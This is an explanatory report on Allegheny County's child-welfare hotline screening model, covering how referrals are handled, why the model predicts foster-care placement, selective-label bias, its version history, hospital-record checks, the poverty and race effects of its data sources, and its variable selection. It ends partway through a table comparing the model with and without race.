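# The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: Which Human Choices Decide Which Families Are Investigated

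## What is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and how does a hotline call become an investigation?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consult when deciding which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The county includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents. Its Department of Human Services (DHS) began using the tool on August 1, 2016, and was still using it in late 2026. For every child in a reported household, the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. Hotline staff see the highest of these estimates as a score from 1 to 20. They consider this score alongside the allegation and the family's records, then either open an investigation ("screen in") or close the report without one ("screen out").

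*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) calls the Allegheny Family Screening Tool the first automated predictive model to aid decisions in child protection. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county. Most of the procedure around the score is older than the tool, and some of the most consequential decisions about a family come before the tool produces a score.

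### From the call to the decision

A report of suspected abuse or neglect, which the county calls a referral, starts with someone who is worried about a child, such as a neighbor, a teacher, or another professional whom the law requires to report. The person can call the county's hotline or ChildLine, the state hotline, which forwards its reports to the county by email. Suppose a teacher calls about an eight-year-old girl who comes to school hungry and whose mother drinks. The girl lives with her mother and a fourteen-year-old brother.

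The first decision about this family is a legal one, made by state staff, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Pennsylvania divides referrals between two statutes. A Child Protective Services (CPS) referral alleges abuse or severe neglect. County screeners have no discretion over it, and an investigation must begin within 24 hours, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). A General Protective Services (GPS) referral alleges a risk of harm. Examples include neglect, truancy and parents' substance use, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), which the county commissioned from Stanford University. A CPS investigation can put a perpetrator's name on a state registry, but a GPS investigation cannot. The county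 may investigate a GPS referral or dismiss it, and the score plays a part only in that choice, although the software also calculates one for CPS referrals. The teacher's call becomes a GPS referral.

Next, a screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any household members the caller left out. The screener then looks up each person in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the jail, mental health services and other agencies. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that these records contain hundreds of data elements and are hard for workers to use systematically in each case. Screeners also had access to the records before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not confirm that they had looked. They also did not normally learn what happened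 to the families about whom they had made a recommendation.

The screener also rates the case from 1 to 3 on both the level of risk and the severity of the threat to the child's safety. The product of the two ratings is the screener's own risk and safety score, so a case with moderate risk (2) and a severe threat (3) gets a 6. The screener generates the AFST score, with one click, only after completing the referral's entries for people, allegations, risk and safety. The calculation covers every child in the household, whether or not the caller described that child as a victim. For some high and low scores, the display replaces the number with a label that gives a default or a recommendation.

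The county does not score a referral when it has nothing beyond demographic details, such as age and address, on anyone in the referral. In April 2017, about 10 percent of incoming referrals fell into this group, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Staff assess these families as they did before the county adopted the tool.

The screener makes a recommendation, and a call-screening supervisor decides. The supervisor has the screener's account of the call, the history and the score, and may go against any of them. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. If the two want to know more before deciding, they can send a colleague to visit the family, a step the county calls a field screen. Until 2016, staff could not screen out a GPS referral involving a child aged six or younger without such a visit. The county narrowed that rule when it introduced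 the tool.

If the supervisor screens the teacher's referral in, it usually goes to one of five regional offices. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has to finish within 60 days of the report. The investigator and a different supervisor then decide whether to open a case for services. Removing a child requires a court order.

Allegheny County DHS stated in an April 2024 research review that neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. In 2019, the county had considered sharing it with managers and supervisors of investigations. It is less clear who has access to the score before the decision whether to investigate. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that the field-screening unit received training and access around 2018, while the county wrote in April 2019 that only call screeners and their supervisors could see the score.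 In either case, the score can affect what later happens to a family, including removal, only through the decision whether to investigate.

Staff have not always followed this order. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and calls had increased, they began sorting referrals into piles (serious, possibly serious, probably not serious) before completing the review or running the tool. Some families in the last pile received high scores a week or two later. The county had no monitoring that would have caught the practice and admitted that it was lucky to notice. It has since added staff support and a system that tracks how long each referral waits for a score and a decision.

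### What callers and the law settle first

The tool can only sort families that somebody has reported. Rittenhouse and colleagues found, in data from 2010 to 2020, that Black residents made up 13 percent of the county's population, yet about half of its referrals involved a Black child. The developers of the second version described incoming referrals as the most racially disproportionate step in the process. The number of referrals also depends on reporting rules, and the model's settings do not affect it. A Pennsylvania law on mandated reporting took effect at the start of 2015 and raised the number considerably, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince add that it may have changed the underlying level of risk among referrals.

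Screeners also have no say over reports legally classified as CPS, so the score is irrelevant for about a fifth of referrals. The exact share depends on the year and the method of counting. In 2015, 17 percent of reports to the county fell under the CPS statute. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a share of about 21 percent for the nineteen months before the tool was introduced and 18 percent for a period that began in October 2019. In 2017 the hotline received 15,768 referrals, of which 11,751 were GPS and the rest, roughly a quarter, were either CPS or had no designation.

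Before there was any score, staff screened in nearly half of the remaining referrals. Between April 2010 and early May 2016, they screened in 55,513 of 116,436 GPS referrals, or 48 percent. The rate was somewhat lower towards the end, at 45.5 percent in the year from December 2014.

These figures suggest that, of every 100 referrals in the years before the tool, the law required investigation of roughly 17. Staff would have chosen to investigate about 40 of the other 83 and closed 43. About three in ten investigations therefore did not depend on hotline staff's discretion. If a tenth of GPS referrals have no score, the tool can directly influence decisions on only about 75 referrals in 100, and it changes a decision only where staff would otherwise have decided differently.

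Without the tool, staff already investigated GPS referrals more often when the model would have rated the family as riskier. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince calculated, after the fact, the scores that a later version of the model would have given to children referred between January 2015 and July 2016. Staff had screened in 31 percent of the children in the lowest risk category, 47 percent in the middle one and 51 percent in the highest, so the rate rose only modestly with risk, and little between the top two categories. The county's own account of its earlier practice is that staff screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases and three in four of the children whom the model would have flagged, a much better result for the staff than 51 percent. The two sets of figures come from different years and different versions of the model, and neither measures how many children were actually being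 harmed.

### Who built it, and which version is in use

In 2014 the county asked for proposals to make better use of its linked data in general. It received fifteen and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist then at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The project settled on the hotline only in mid-2015. The Richard King Mellon Foundation, Casey Family Programs and a pool of local foundations helped pay for development and evaluation. The first version cost $1,185,424, of which $500,000 went to Auckland for the model, $280,000 to the consulting firm Deloitte for technology, and the remaining third to two outside evaluations.

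The county also had two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, review the model before launch. The county calls their analysis independent, but both belonged to the consortium that submitted the winning proposal.

The county has revised the tool several times, and the sources disagree about what to call the later models. Version 2 replaced Version 1 on November 29, 2018, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, or in December, according to one of the county's documents. The new model used LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little. Rittenhouse and colleagues record an update in January 2019 and say that "V3" was in place after July 2019. The county's 2024 review also uses "V3" for scores from July 2019 to December 2020. The American Civil Liberties Union audited the tool with data from the county, and its report, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats the model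 in use in July 2021 as a slightly altered Version 2. The report calls that model "V2.1", the auditors' own name, and reserves "V3" for the model in use at the time of writing in 2023.

| Model | Dates | Source of the date or label |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | August 1, 2016 to November 2018 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince; Allegheny County DHS |
| V2 (LASSO) | From November 29, 2018 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
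| Updated LASSO model | January 2019 | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| "V3" | In place after July 2019 | Rittenhouse and colleagues; Allegheny County DHS |
| "V2.1" | In use in July 2021 | ACLU |
| "V3" | In use in 2023 | ACLU |

The ACLU's V2.1 and the county's V3 may well be the same model, but the ACLU received separate information about the model it calls V3. Either the county changed the model again between 2021 and 2023 without giving it a new number, or the two parties count revisions differently. Findings about "V3" from the two sources may therefore concern different models. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool in the present tense but gives no date or version number.

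### Reading the score and its accuracy

The score is a rank. The developers ordered the model's estimates for a large set of past referrals and cut the list into twenty equal parts, or ventiles. A child with a score of 20 has an estimated probability as high as those in the top 5 percent of that list, and a child with a 10 falls just below the middle. Even among children with the highest score, fewer than half are later removed from their homes, according to the ACLU.

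Developers and critics both describe the model's accuracy by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. For example, suppose two children who were later removed had scores of 18 and 9, and two who stayed at home had scores of 12 and 4. The removed child has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (18 against 12, 18 against 4, and 9 against 4), so the AUC is 75 percent, whereas random scoring would average 50 percent.

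That is close to the real figure. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC of 76 percent for Version 2. For Version 1, the developers first reported 77 to 78 percent, then found that this was too high because siblings could appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The county's corrected figure is 70 percent. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, cites 72 percent for Allegheny from a 2019 internal report.

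An AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It would be the same whether the county investigated every family scoring above 10 or only those above 19, so it doesn't measure how many families the county investigates because of the tool, or how many of those investigations were warranted.

### What it means for a stage to have influence

Suppose that after the teacher's call, the model gives the girl an 8 and her brother, who has a longer history with the county, an 18. The higher score counts for the whole household. Because it is an 18 and the home has children under 16, staff see a "High-Risk Protocol" label and no number. The default is to investigate, the supervisor lets it stand, and an investigator visits. If the designers had instead based the display on the alleged victim's score alone, staff would see a low-risk label and a default to screen out, because the girl scored an 8 and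 no child in the home is under seven. The supervisor would then close the referral, even though the family, the allegation, the records and the model are the same. The ACLU uses a similar hypothetical family, with three children, to argue that such a choice is a policy decision even if it looks like a technical detail.

For this family, the display rule, the supervisor and the legal classification were each decisive. The supervisor could have overridden the default, and a CPS referral would have led to an investigation whatever the score. Because several stages can be decisive in the same case, their influence cannot be divided into shares that add up to 100 percent.

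A stage's influence over the overall pattern is the share of referrals whose outcome would differ if people had made the choice at that stage differently. Suppose staff investigate 48 of 100 GPS referrals. If the alternative display rule would close six of those investigations and open no others, its influence is 6 percent, and the screening rate falls to 42 percent. Another choice, such as having the model predict a different outcome, might close ten of the 48 investigations and open ten among the other 52 referrals. Its influence is 20 percent, but the screening rate stays at 48 percent. An evaluator who looked only at the rate would miss the change in outcome for those twenty families.

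Nobody observes both outcomes for the same family. Researchers can compare periods or groups, but something else may have changed too. They can also recalculate old scores under a different rule. This is more exact, but it only shows how many families' scores would change, and the supervisor would have investigated some of those families anyway.

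## Who chose what the tool predicts, and what did that choice change?

County officials and the research team chose the model's target together. According to Allegheny County DHS, they decided in mid-2015 to use prediction at the hotline because they judged it the most promising and ethical option and the easiest to put into practice. A call raises the questions of whether the child is in danger now and whether the child is likely to come to harm over the following months and years. The team chose to have the score predict the longer-term risk, which they called "long arc" risk.

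They borrowed the reasoning from medicine. A doctor who is treating a patient's present crisis may overlook signs that the patient will soon be back in the hospital, and a readmission score prompts the doctor to consider them. Hotline screeners likewise concentrate on the allegation, so the team wanted a score that would summarize what the allegation leaves out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes the intended use as helping staff recognize high-risk cases when the call itself is inconclusive. In the training before launch, the county told staff that the score did not reflect the current allegation at all. (Version 2 changed this by adding the allegation to the predictors.)

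The choice of how far ahead to predict affects which families score highest. The teacher who called about the hungry eight-year-old reported nothing about her fourteen-year-old brother, but his long history with the county gives the household its score of 18. Allegheny County DHS reported that many of the highest-scoring real referrals also involve older children with long records, and that screening staff often do not see the allegations as abuse or neglect.

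### The candidate outcomes

The team wanted to estimate the chance that a child would come to harm if the agency did nothing. To measure this directly, they would have needed records of reported children whom the agency then left alone for two years, but child-protection records contain no such group. Hotline staff had screened in about half of the children in the county's data, and the investigations affected what happened to those children afterwards. The team therefore looked for a recorded event that could stand in for harm.

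Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment, which Pennsylvania reviews under a law called Act 33, are objective outcomes, and county leaders gave them the highest priority. They are also rare. For the period from April 2010 to February 2015, the team found 21 children who suffered such an incident more than 50 days after a hotline call. The 50-day gap excluded calls about the incident itself. Staff had screened out ten of the 21. There were too few cases to support a model that weighs dozens of facts about each family, so the team kept these incidents for checking the model and setting its cutoff.

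Substantiation, an investigator's finding that maltreatment occurred, would have been another natural outcome to predict. But most referrals are GPS, and the developers reported that substantiated maltreatment had no very meaningful definition in GPS cases.

That left two outcomes, one for each decision a screener can make. One model would predict whether a screened-out child would be re-referred within two years, because screening a child out looks sound if nobody reports the child again. The other would predict whether a screened-in child would be placed in foster care within two years, because screening a child in looks sound if the child is later placed. In referrals from March 2010 to April 2014, 53 percent of the screened-out children were reported again within two years, and 13 percent of the screened-in children entered foster care.

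The developers acknowledged that both outcomes are ambiguous. If nobody calls again, the child may be safe, or may be in danger that nobody has noticed. A placement may mean that staff correctly identified a child in danger, or that an investigation failed to keep a family together. Screened-in children were placed more often than the rest, 13 percent against 5 percent, though one might expect the opposite if investigations were good at preventing removals. The higher rate looks like good screening only if we assume that many of the removals would have happened anyway.

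### Outcomes that appear on only one path

The developers could fit each model only to children on the matching path. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral. They built and tested the placement model on the 45,801 records in which staff had screened the child in, and set aside the other 44 percent. But the county runs the model on every referral with enough data, including the kinds that staff used to screen out.

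Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A person's decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Suppose 100 families have identical records. Callers describe something alarming in 40 of them, staff investigate those 40, and eight have a child placed in foster care. The model's estimate for families with these records is 8 in 40, or 20 percent. If staff had also investigated the 60 milder cases, there might have been three more placements, and the rate would have been 11 in 100, or 11 percent. The next family with the same records still gets an estimate of 20 percent, however mild the call. Because the score is a rank, such an overestimate changes a family's score only if it is larger for some types of family than for others. That is likely, since staff were stricter in selecting some types of case than others.

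Reweighting the data can correct some of this distortion, but only if staff investigated at least a few cases of every type. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that experienced screeners may close certain types of call without an investigation almost every time. The data then contain almost no outcomes for those types, so the model's estimates for them are extrapolated from other calls. The investigation can also change the outcome. If a visit leads to help that prevents a removal, the records show no placement, and the model rates similar families as low-risk.

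Even a perfect estimate of placement would leave out something that a screener needs to know, namely whether an investigation would do any good. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the distinction formally. Let X stand for a family's records. Let Y(1) equal 1 if the child would come to harm with an investigation and 0 otherwise, and let Y(0) be the same without one. For families with records X, the average benefit of investigating is

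E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X],

where E means the average. If an investigation would lower one child's chance of harm from 30 to 10 percent and leave another's at 40 percent, the second child has the higher risk but only the first gains anything. Version 1 estimated neither part of this difference. Its placement model gave the probability of a removal after an investigation, and its re-referral model gave the probability of a new report without one. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless because they concern different events.

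The people at highest risk may not be the ones a service helps most. Liu and colleagues discuss an American program that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they would probably draw unemployment benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. The predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency may still have moral reasons to put the children at greatest risk first, as Liu and colleagues also note, but it then needs to defend that priority on moral grounds.

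### Why Version 2 dropped re-referral

Version 1 calculated two scores for every child, one for foster care placement and one for a new report, but screeners saw only the highest score in the household, so a 15 could refer to either outcome. The two scores tended to be high for different families. When the developers applied Version 1 to past referrals, 22 percent of children in the "mandatory screen-in" class, which depended on placement scores alone, entered foster care within two years, compared with 9 percent in the class below. But children in the class below were more likely to be reported again.

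Vaithianathan and colleagues gave several reasons for dropping re-referral and predicting only placement in Version 2. High re-referral scores could reflect custody disputes and other situations in which people call repeatedly about the same issue. A model that predicted reports tended to rank Black children higher, because they are so overrepresented in incoming reports. Screeners found that calls with high re-referral scores often did not seem to merit an investigation. A comparison with hospital records suggested that re-referral scores did not help predict injuries beyond what placement scores already did.

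The developers' 2017 figures suggest another weakness in predicting re-referral, which depends on who has a duty to report. The re-referral model had an AUC of 73 percent overall, but 68 percent for referrals from early 2014, whose two-year follow-up overlapped with the 2015 expansion of mandated reporting. The placement model had no comparable drop.

Vaithianathan and colleagues illustrate Version 1's display with two children. The older one scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger one scores 7 and 11. Version 1 showed the highest of the four scores, 15. With the placement scores alone, it would have shown 12. Dropping the re-referral scores can only lower the displayed score or leave it unchanged, but Version 2 also had a new placement model, which could move a family's score in either direction.

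The change would probably have mattered little for this family. In Version 1, a score of 15 was at the bottom of the high category and 12 was in the medium category. Staff screened in 47 percent of high referrals and 42 percent of medium ones. If the category alone caused that difference, moving 100 such families from high to medium would have prevented about five investigations. The real number is probably smaller, because the families also had different histories, which staff could read. The change could not by itself create or remove a default to investigate, since the county had always based that default on placement scores.

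### Does placement measure harm or the agency's behavior?

The main objection to the remaining target is that a removal is an act of the child-welfare system. If the agency watches some families more closely, or removes their children more readily, then facts about those families will predict removal even when their children are in no greater danger. The developers called this a valid concern. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) relays a related criticism, that the developers' design decisions are in effect policy choices made without democratic oversight.

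The county replied in 2019 that a judge decides on placement and that attorneys represent the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is only partly convincing, because a judge can refuse a removal, but hotline staff, investigators and caseworkers largely determine which families come before the judge. In the same reply, the county called re-referral independent because reports come from the community, although Version 2 had already dropped re-referral by then. A better argument for placement, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the county, is that removal is such a serious step that it depends less on the habits of individual workers than other outcomes do.

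Predicting placement can also miss children in danger, many of whom never enter foster care because services or other help make a removal unnecessary. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether a model trained on placement overlooks these children. They used the first call about each child between 2010 and 2014, a total of 46,544 calls from before the county had a tool. They trained one model to predict placement and another to predict the screeners' decisions. Then they took the quarter of screened-in cases that each model ranked highest and checked how many had ended in substantiation or an offer of services, neither of which they had used in training.

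The model trained on screeners' decisions picked out substantially more substantiated cases than the placement model, and more cases that led to services, but the placement model was much better at picking out placements. De-Arteaga and colleagues also built a combined model, which used the screeners' decisions where the data implied that nearly all screeners would have agreed, and placement elsewhere. It did considerably better than the placement model on services and substantiation, and about as well on placement. A different target would have put different families at the top of the ranking. But the share of the highest-ranked calls that involved a Black child hardly changed. It was 52 percent under the placement model and 51 percent under each of the other two.

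Agency staff also decide substantiation and services, and the developers had rejected substantiation as a poorly defined outcome. The experiment is therefore good evidence that placement omits part of what the agency's workers regard as risk, but it cannot show which ranking better reflects actual harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues also worry that if screeners come to treat likely removal as the reason to investigate, families may see every investigator as someone who has come to take their children.

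How much the choice of target matters depends on how the agency uses the prediction. Allegheny County's second model, Hello Baby, estimates the likelihood of foster care by age three, and the county uses it to offer families early support. Both models predict placement, but *AI Mismatches* (2025) judges Hello Baby's design more feasible and better aligned with its goals.

### Checking the score against hospital records

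The developers used records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use, to test whether the score also correlates with harm recorded outside the agency. A third party linked the hospital's records to the agency's by name, date of birth and Social Security number. About a quarter of the 64,371 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016 had at least one emergency visit or hospital stay in the hospital data, which covered 2002 to 2015.

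Under Version 1, children with higher placement scores were more likely to have a hospital visit for an injury, and the relative difference was greatest for injuries that suggest violence or distress. Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14 percent had a hospital visit for physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. For self-inflicted injury, the rates were 0.65 and 0.03 percent. The rates for accidental falls were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent.

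This first comparison had a flaw. It used the highest score a child ever received and counted hospital visits both before and after the report. A child with five reports had five chances of a high score, and an injury could itself have led to the report that produced the score. For Version 2, the developers repeated the analysis in several ways, some of which counted only injuries after the referral. They also compared referrals that met the high-risk protocol with all others:

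| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These are odds ratios, so a value of 1 means no association. If 10 in 100 unflagged children had a later injury visit (odds of 10 to 90), an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16 in 100 flagged children had one.

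Cancer serves as a placebo test because maltreatment does not cause it. A link between the score and cancer would suggest that the score reflects something else, such as which families use this hospital. For all children together, the link was weak and compatible with chance (the 95 percent interval ran from 0.95 to 1.61). Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that the tool identifies the risk of abuse-related injuries only. But for non-Black children the cancer ratio was 1.68, slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injury, and its interval of 1.16 to 2.43 excludes 1. There were few cancer cases, so this may be due to chance, but it weakens the evidence for the group in which the score seemed to work best.

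Vaithianathan made a larger claim in August 2020, when *JAMA Pediatrics* published a hospital study she co-wrote. A news release from Auckland University of Technology, *algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, quotes her as saying that the study settled the debate over removal as a proxy for harm. Children with scores in the top 5 percent were nine times as likely as those in the bottom half to have a hospital visit for an abusive injury, and ten times as likely to have one for suicide or self-harm. These ratios are much larger than those in the table partly because the study left out children with scores between those two groups.

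About 2 in 100 of the highest-scoring children had a hospital visit for an abusive injury, compared with 0.2 in 100 of the low-scoring children. Among 10,000 reported children, the top 5 percent would be 500 children and the bottom half would be 5,000, so each group would include about ten children with such a visit. A high score does indicate greater danger, but 98 percent of the children who have one show no abusive injury in the hospital data.

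The hospital evidence rules out the strongest form of the proxy objection, that the score reflects only the agency's habits. It is much weaker evidence about neglect, the main subject of GPS referrals, since a child who comes to school hungry may never appear in an emergency room. It also doesn't show whether investigations protect high-scoring children. AUT quotes Vaithianathan as suggesting that more intervention for these children may reduce harm, but testing that would require comparing similar children with and without an investigation. The records were linked only once, and the hospital data end in 2015, before the county had used the tool on a single call.

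The association between score and injury was stronger among white children, and Vaithianathan inferred from this that the agency may be underprotecting them. The same result also means that a high score is a weaker sign of injury for a Black child, as one would expect if some Black families score high because people report them more often. When Vaithianathan and colleagues compared Version 2's scores with actual placements instead of injuries, they found the opposite pattern, with non-Black children scoring slightly too high relative to Black children.

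The developers also checked the scores against deaths and near-deaths, but they could calculate a Version 1 placement score for only 18 of the calls that came more than 50 days before such an incident. Nine of the 18 scored 15 or higher. If the scores were uninformative, about five would have scored that high, because six of the twenty score levels are 15 or above. The difference is only about four calls. For Version 2, each additional point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children. That association is statistically significant, but it implies a difference of only about 1.4 per 1,000 between a score of 1 and a score of 20.

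### How the county describes the prediction

The developers' 2017 report described the predicted outcome as placement in foster care. In 2019, the county wrote that Version 1 had predicted, over a two-year period, maltreatment "serious enough" for the child to enter out-of-home care. That wording presents placement as a measure of how serious the harm was. The training data record placements, but they do not show whether the children who were placed had suffered harm, or whether children who stayed at home did. Saying that the tool predicts "harm within two years" is even further from what the data record, because it leaves out placement, the only event the developers trained the model to predict. The similar tool tested in *Better Together?* shows workers, next to the score, a chart of how often children at each score level enter foster care within two years.

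## Which records does the tool read, and how much did the modelling choices matter?

The county's Data Warehouse linked records from 21 sources, and the developers chose only a few of them to predict placement. According to Allegheny County DHS's 2017 methodology report, they created variables for everyone named in a referral: the child being scored, other children, parents, alleged perpetrators and other adults. Some variables record whether a person ever had contact with an agency, and others measure how much contact there was in the last 90, 180, 365 or 548 days.

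### The sources in Versions 1 and 2

Vaithianathan and colleagues describe what changed when Version 2 replaced Version 1:

| Records | Version 1 | Version 2 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Yes | Yes | |
| County jail | Yes | Yes | |
| Juvenile probation | Yes | Yes | |
| Poverty rate of the neighborhood | Yes | Yes | |
| Behavioral health | Diagnoses and dates of service | Any past service, and time since the last | Agencies redefined the diagnosis categories |
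| Public benefits | Yes | No | New data no longer matched the old |
| Birth records | No | Yes | The county began to receive them |
| Current allegation | No | Yes | Screeners asked for it |

The county dropped the benefits records because the incoming data had changed and no longer matched the data from which the developers had calculated the model's weights, not because of criticism. The mental health and addiction diagnoses had the same problem. Some diagnoses became much more or less common in the data while Version 1 was in use, only because agencies had redefined them, and the county had no automatic check that would have caught the shift. The developers found no way to translate between the old and new categories, so they removed most of these variables and planned to restore them in another form. According to the ACLU, the model in use in 2023 included diagnoses again.

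The allegation is the only input that was added because somebody argued that the score should reflect it. The developers had left it out to focus on long-term risk, but Allegheny County DHS "yielded" to its screeners because including it gave the screeners more confidence in the score. The allegation now counts twice, once in the screener's own judgment and once in the score. When the teacher reports that the eight-year-old comes to school hungry and that her mother drinks, the screener weighs both claims, and both also enter the score under the categories of neglect and caregiver substance abuse.

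Version 2 does not use the benefits files, but it still uses information about poverty. Its variables include the neighborhood's poverty rate, the mother's education, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

State rules also limit what the tool can read. The county keeps child-welfare reports for a set time, from one year and 120 days for an unfounded report to five years and 120 days, or until the child turns 23, for a founded one. After the county expunges a report, the model can't use it. Until then, the report counts even if no investigator substantiated it, because the county found that earlier reports help predict placement either way. The score can also miss records because of matching errors. If a person has two identification numbers in the Data Warehouse and the software fails to connect them, the score leaves out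 any records stored under the second.

### Who appears in the records

Virginia Eubanks spent a year reporting on the tool for her book *Automating Inequality*. In a public reply to the county's criticism of the book, Eubanks (2018) argued that the tool has data only on families who use public services, so parents who pay for a private therapist, nanny or rehabilitation clinic do not appear in it. Erin Dalton, who directed the county's data office, had told her, "We definitely oversample the poor." Eubanks concluded that poor and working-class families will get higher scores and more scrutiny, which she considers unjust and discriminatory.

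The way the model handles missing information supports the first part of this argument. In Version 2, a variable is set to zero if no underlying record exists, and separate variables mark some kinds of missing data. The county's behavioral-health data cover publicly funded services. A father treated for addiction at a private clinic therefore has the same values in the model as a father who never needed treatment, while a father treated at a public clinic has different ones.

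NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that campaigns against unnecessary child removals, cites Eubanks's count that a quarter of the variables are direct measures of poverty and another quarter measure contact with the child-welfare and juvenile-justice systems. The published list for Version 1 roughly matches the first figure. At least 16 of the 71 variables in the placement model came from benefits records, such as the share of the past year in which a family received food stamps. But the number of variables is a poor guide to their effect, which depends on the weights. Eubanks wrote that the county and the developers had refused to give her the weights. The county wrote in 2019 that they were available on request, and the ACLU later received them.

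The county answered that receiving benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who received none. Eubanks replied that benefits must then raise the score for the other 55 percent. This does not quite follow, since benefits may make no difference for some of those families. Neither side gave the size of the effects. The county's answer also compares families whose other records are all alike, so it does not address wealthier families who have hardly any records.

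The developers largely concede the point about visibility. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) write that agencies keep more data on families simply because they are poor and on welfare, so a model could flag these families more often. If it also counts their past investigations, it will make the original bias worse. They defend the model by comparing it with what staff do without one. Screeners under time pressure may judge a family by its neighborhood or by a recent tragedy in an unrelated case, and decades of research have found that statistical predictions are generally more accurate than those of experts. These are reasons to prefer the model to unaided judgment, if the research applies to hotlines, but they don't justify giving the model every record the county has.

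At community meetings before the launch, county presenters gave residents a different assurance, that the tool used only data the county already collected and owned. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critical study of public participation in such projects, quotes the county documents that record this. The assurance answers a worry about new surveillance, but Eubanks objects to the existing data, which cover some families far more fully than others.

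Under Version 1, staff were least likely to investigate the families whom the county's records missed entirely. They investigated 23 percent of the referrals that had too little data for a score, compared with 31 percent of those with low scores and 41 percent overall. Families without a history may well be safer on average, so the low rate isn't evidence of unfairness by itself.

### From 800 variables to 126

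For Version 1, the developers narrowed more than 800 candidate variables to 112. They first fitted a regression, which gives each variable a weight and adds up the results, to all 76,964 records, each covering one child in one referral. They then dropped every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6. The t-ratio is a variable's estimated weight divided by the uncertainty of that estimate, so a high ratio means the link to the outcome is unlikely to be a coincidence. Next, they refitted the model to a random 30 percent of the records, repeated this 50 times, and kept variables with t-ratios above 2.2. The placement model has 71 variables and the re-referral model has 59, with some appearing in both.

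In footnotes, the developers called both cutoffs "rather arbitrary" and said they had settled on them by trying others. A variable with no real connection to placement would pass a cutoff of 1.6 by chance about 11 times in 100, so if none of the 800 candidates had any real connection, about 88 would still have passed the first round. The second round was much stricter than the small increase from 1.6 to 2.2 suggests. T-ratios grow with the square root of the number of records, so 2.2 in a 30 percent sample is equivalent to about 4 in the full data.

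The ACLU points out that such a cutoff could have decided whether a family's diagnoses or benefits history affected its chance of an investigation. This is true of any single variable, but the effect on the ranking as a whole is probably smaller, because many of the candidate variables measure nearly the same thing. When one drops out, another carries much of its information. For the same reason, the developers warned that even researchers cannot interpret the final list of variables or their weights. A strong predictor may be missing because a similar one took its place.

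Version 2 replaced the two cutoffs with LASSO, which chooses variables and calculates weights in one step. Ordinary regression looks for the weights that fit the past data best. LASSO adds a charge for every weight that is not zero. If b₁ to bₖ are the weights, it minimizes

misfit + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|),

where λ sets the size of the charge. A variable that improves the fit by less than its weight costs ends up with a weight of exactly zero and drops out. With λ at zero, the method is ordinary regression. As λ rises, fewer variables survive.

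To choose λ, the developers divided their training records into ten parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it on the other nine. The ACLU reports that they then took the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the best, which favors a shorter list of variables when the difference in accuracy is small. Of the 451 candidate variables, 126 received a weight. These include 14 categories of current allegation, the number of times the child was reported in the past 90 days, whether the mother smoked before pregnancy, and whether the call came in the morning. The list also contains both the number and the percentage of months a parent spent in jail in the past year, which provide almost the same information.

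LASSO is less arbitrary than two hand-picked t-ratios because anyone with the data can repeat the procedure. People still chose the 451 candidate variables and decided to maximize AUC. The procedure includes no check on whether it is fair to use a variable.

### Leaving out race

The developers did ask that question about race. After an ethical review and long discussions with staff and community stakeholders, the county decided that the model could include race if this substantially improved its accuracy. They built Version 1 both ways and compared the top group, which the tool would label "mandatory screen-in", with the lowest group:

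| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black children as a share of the top group | 56.3% | 51.4% |
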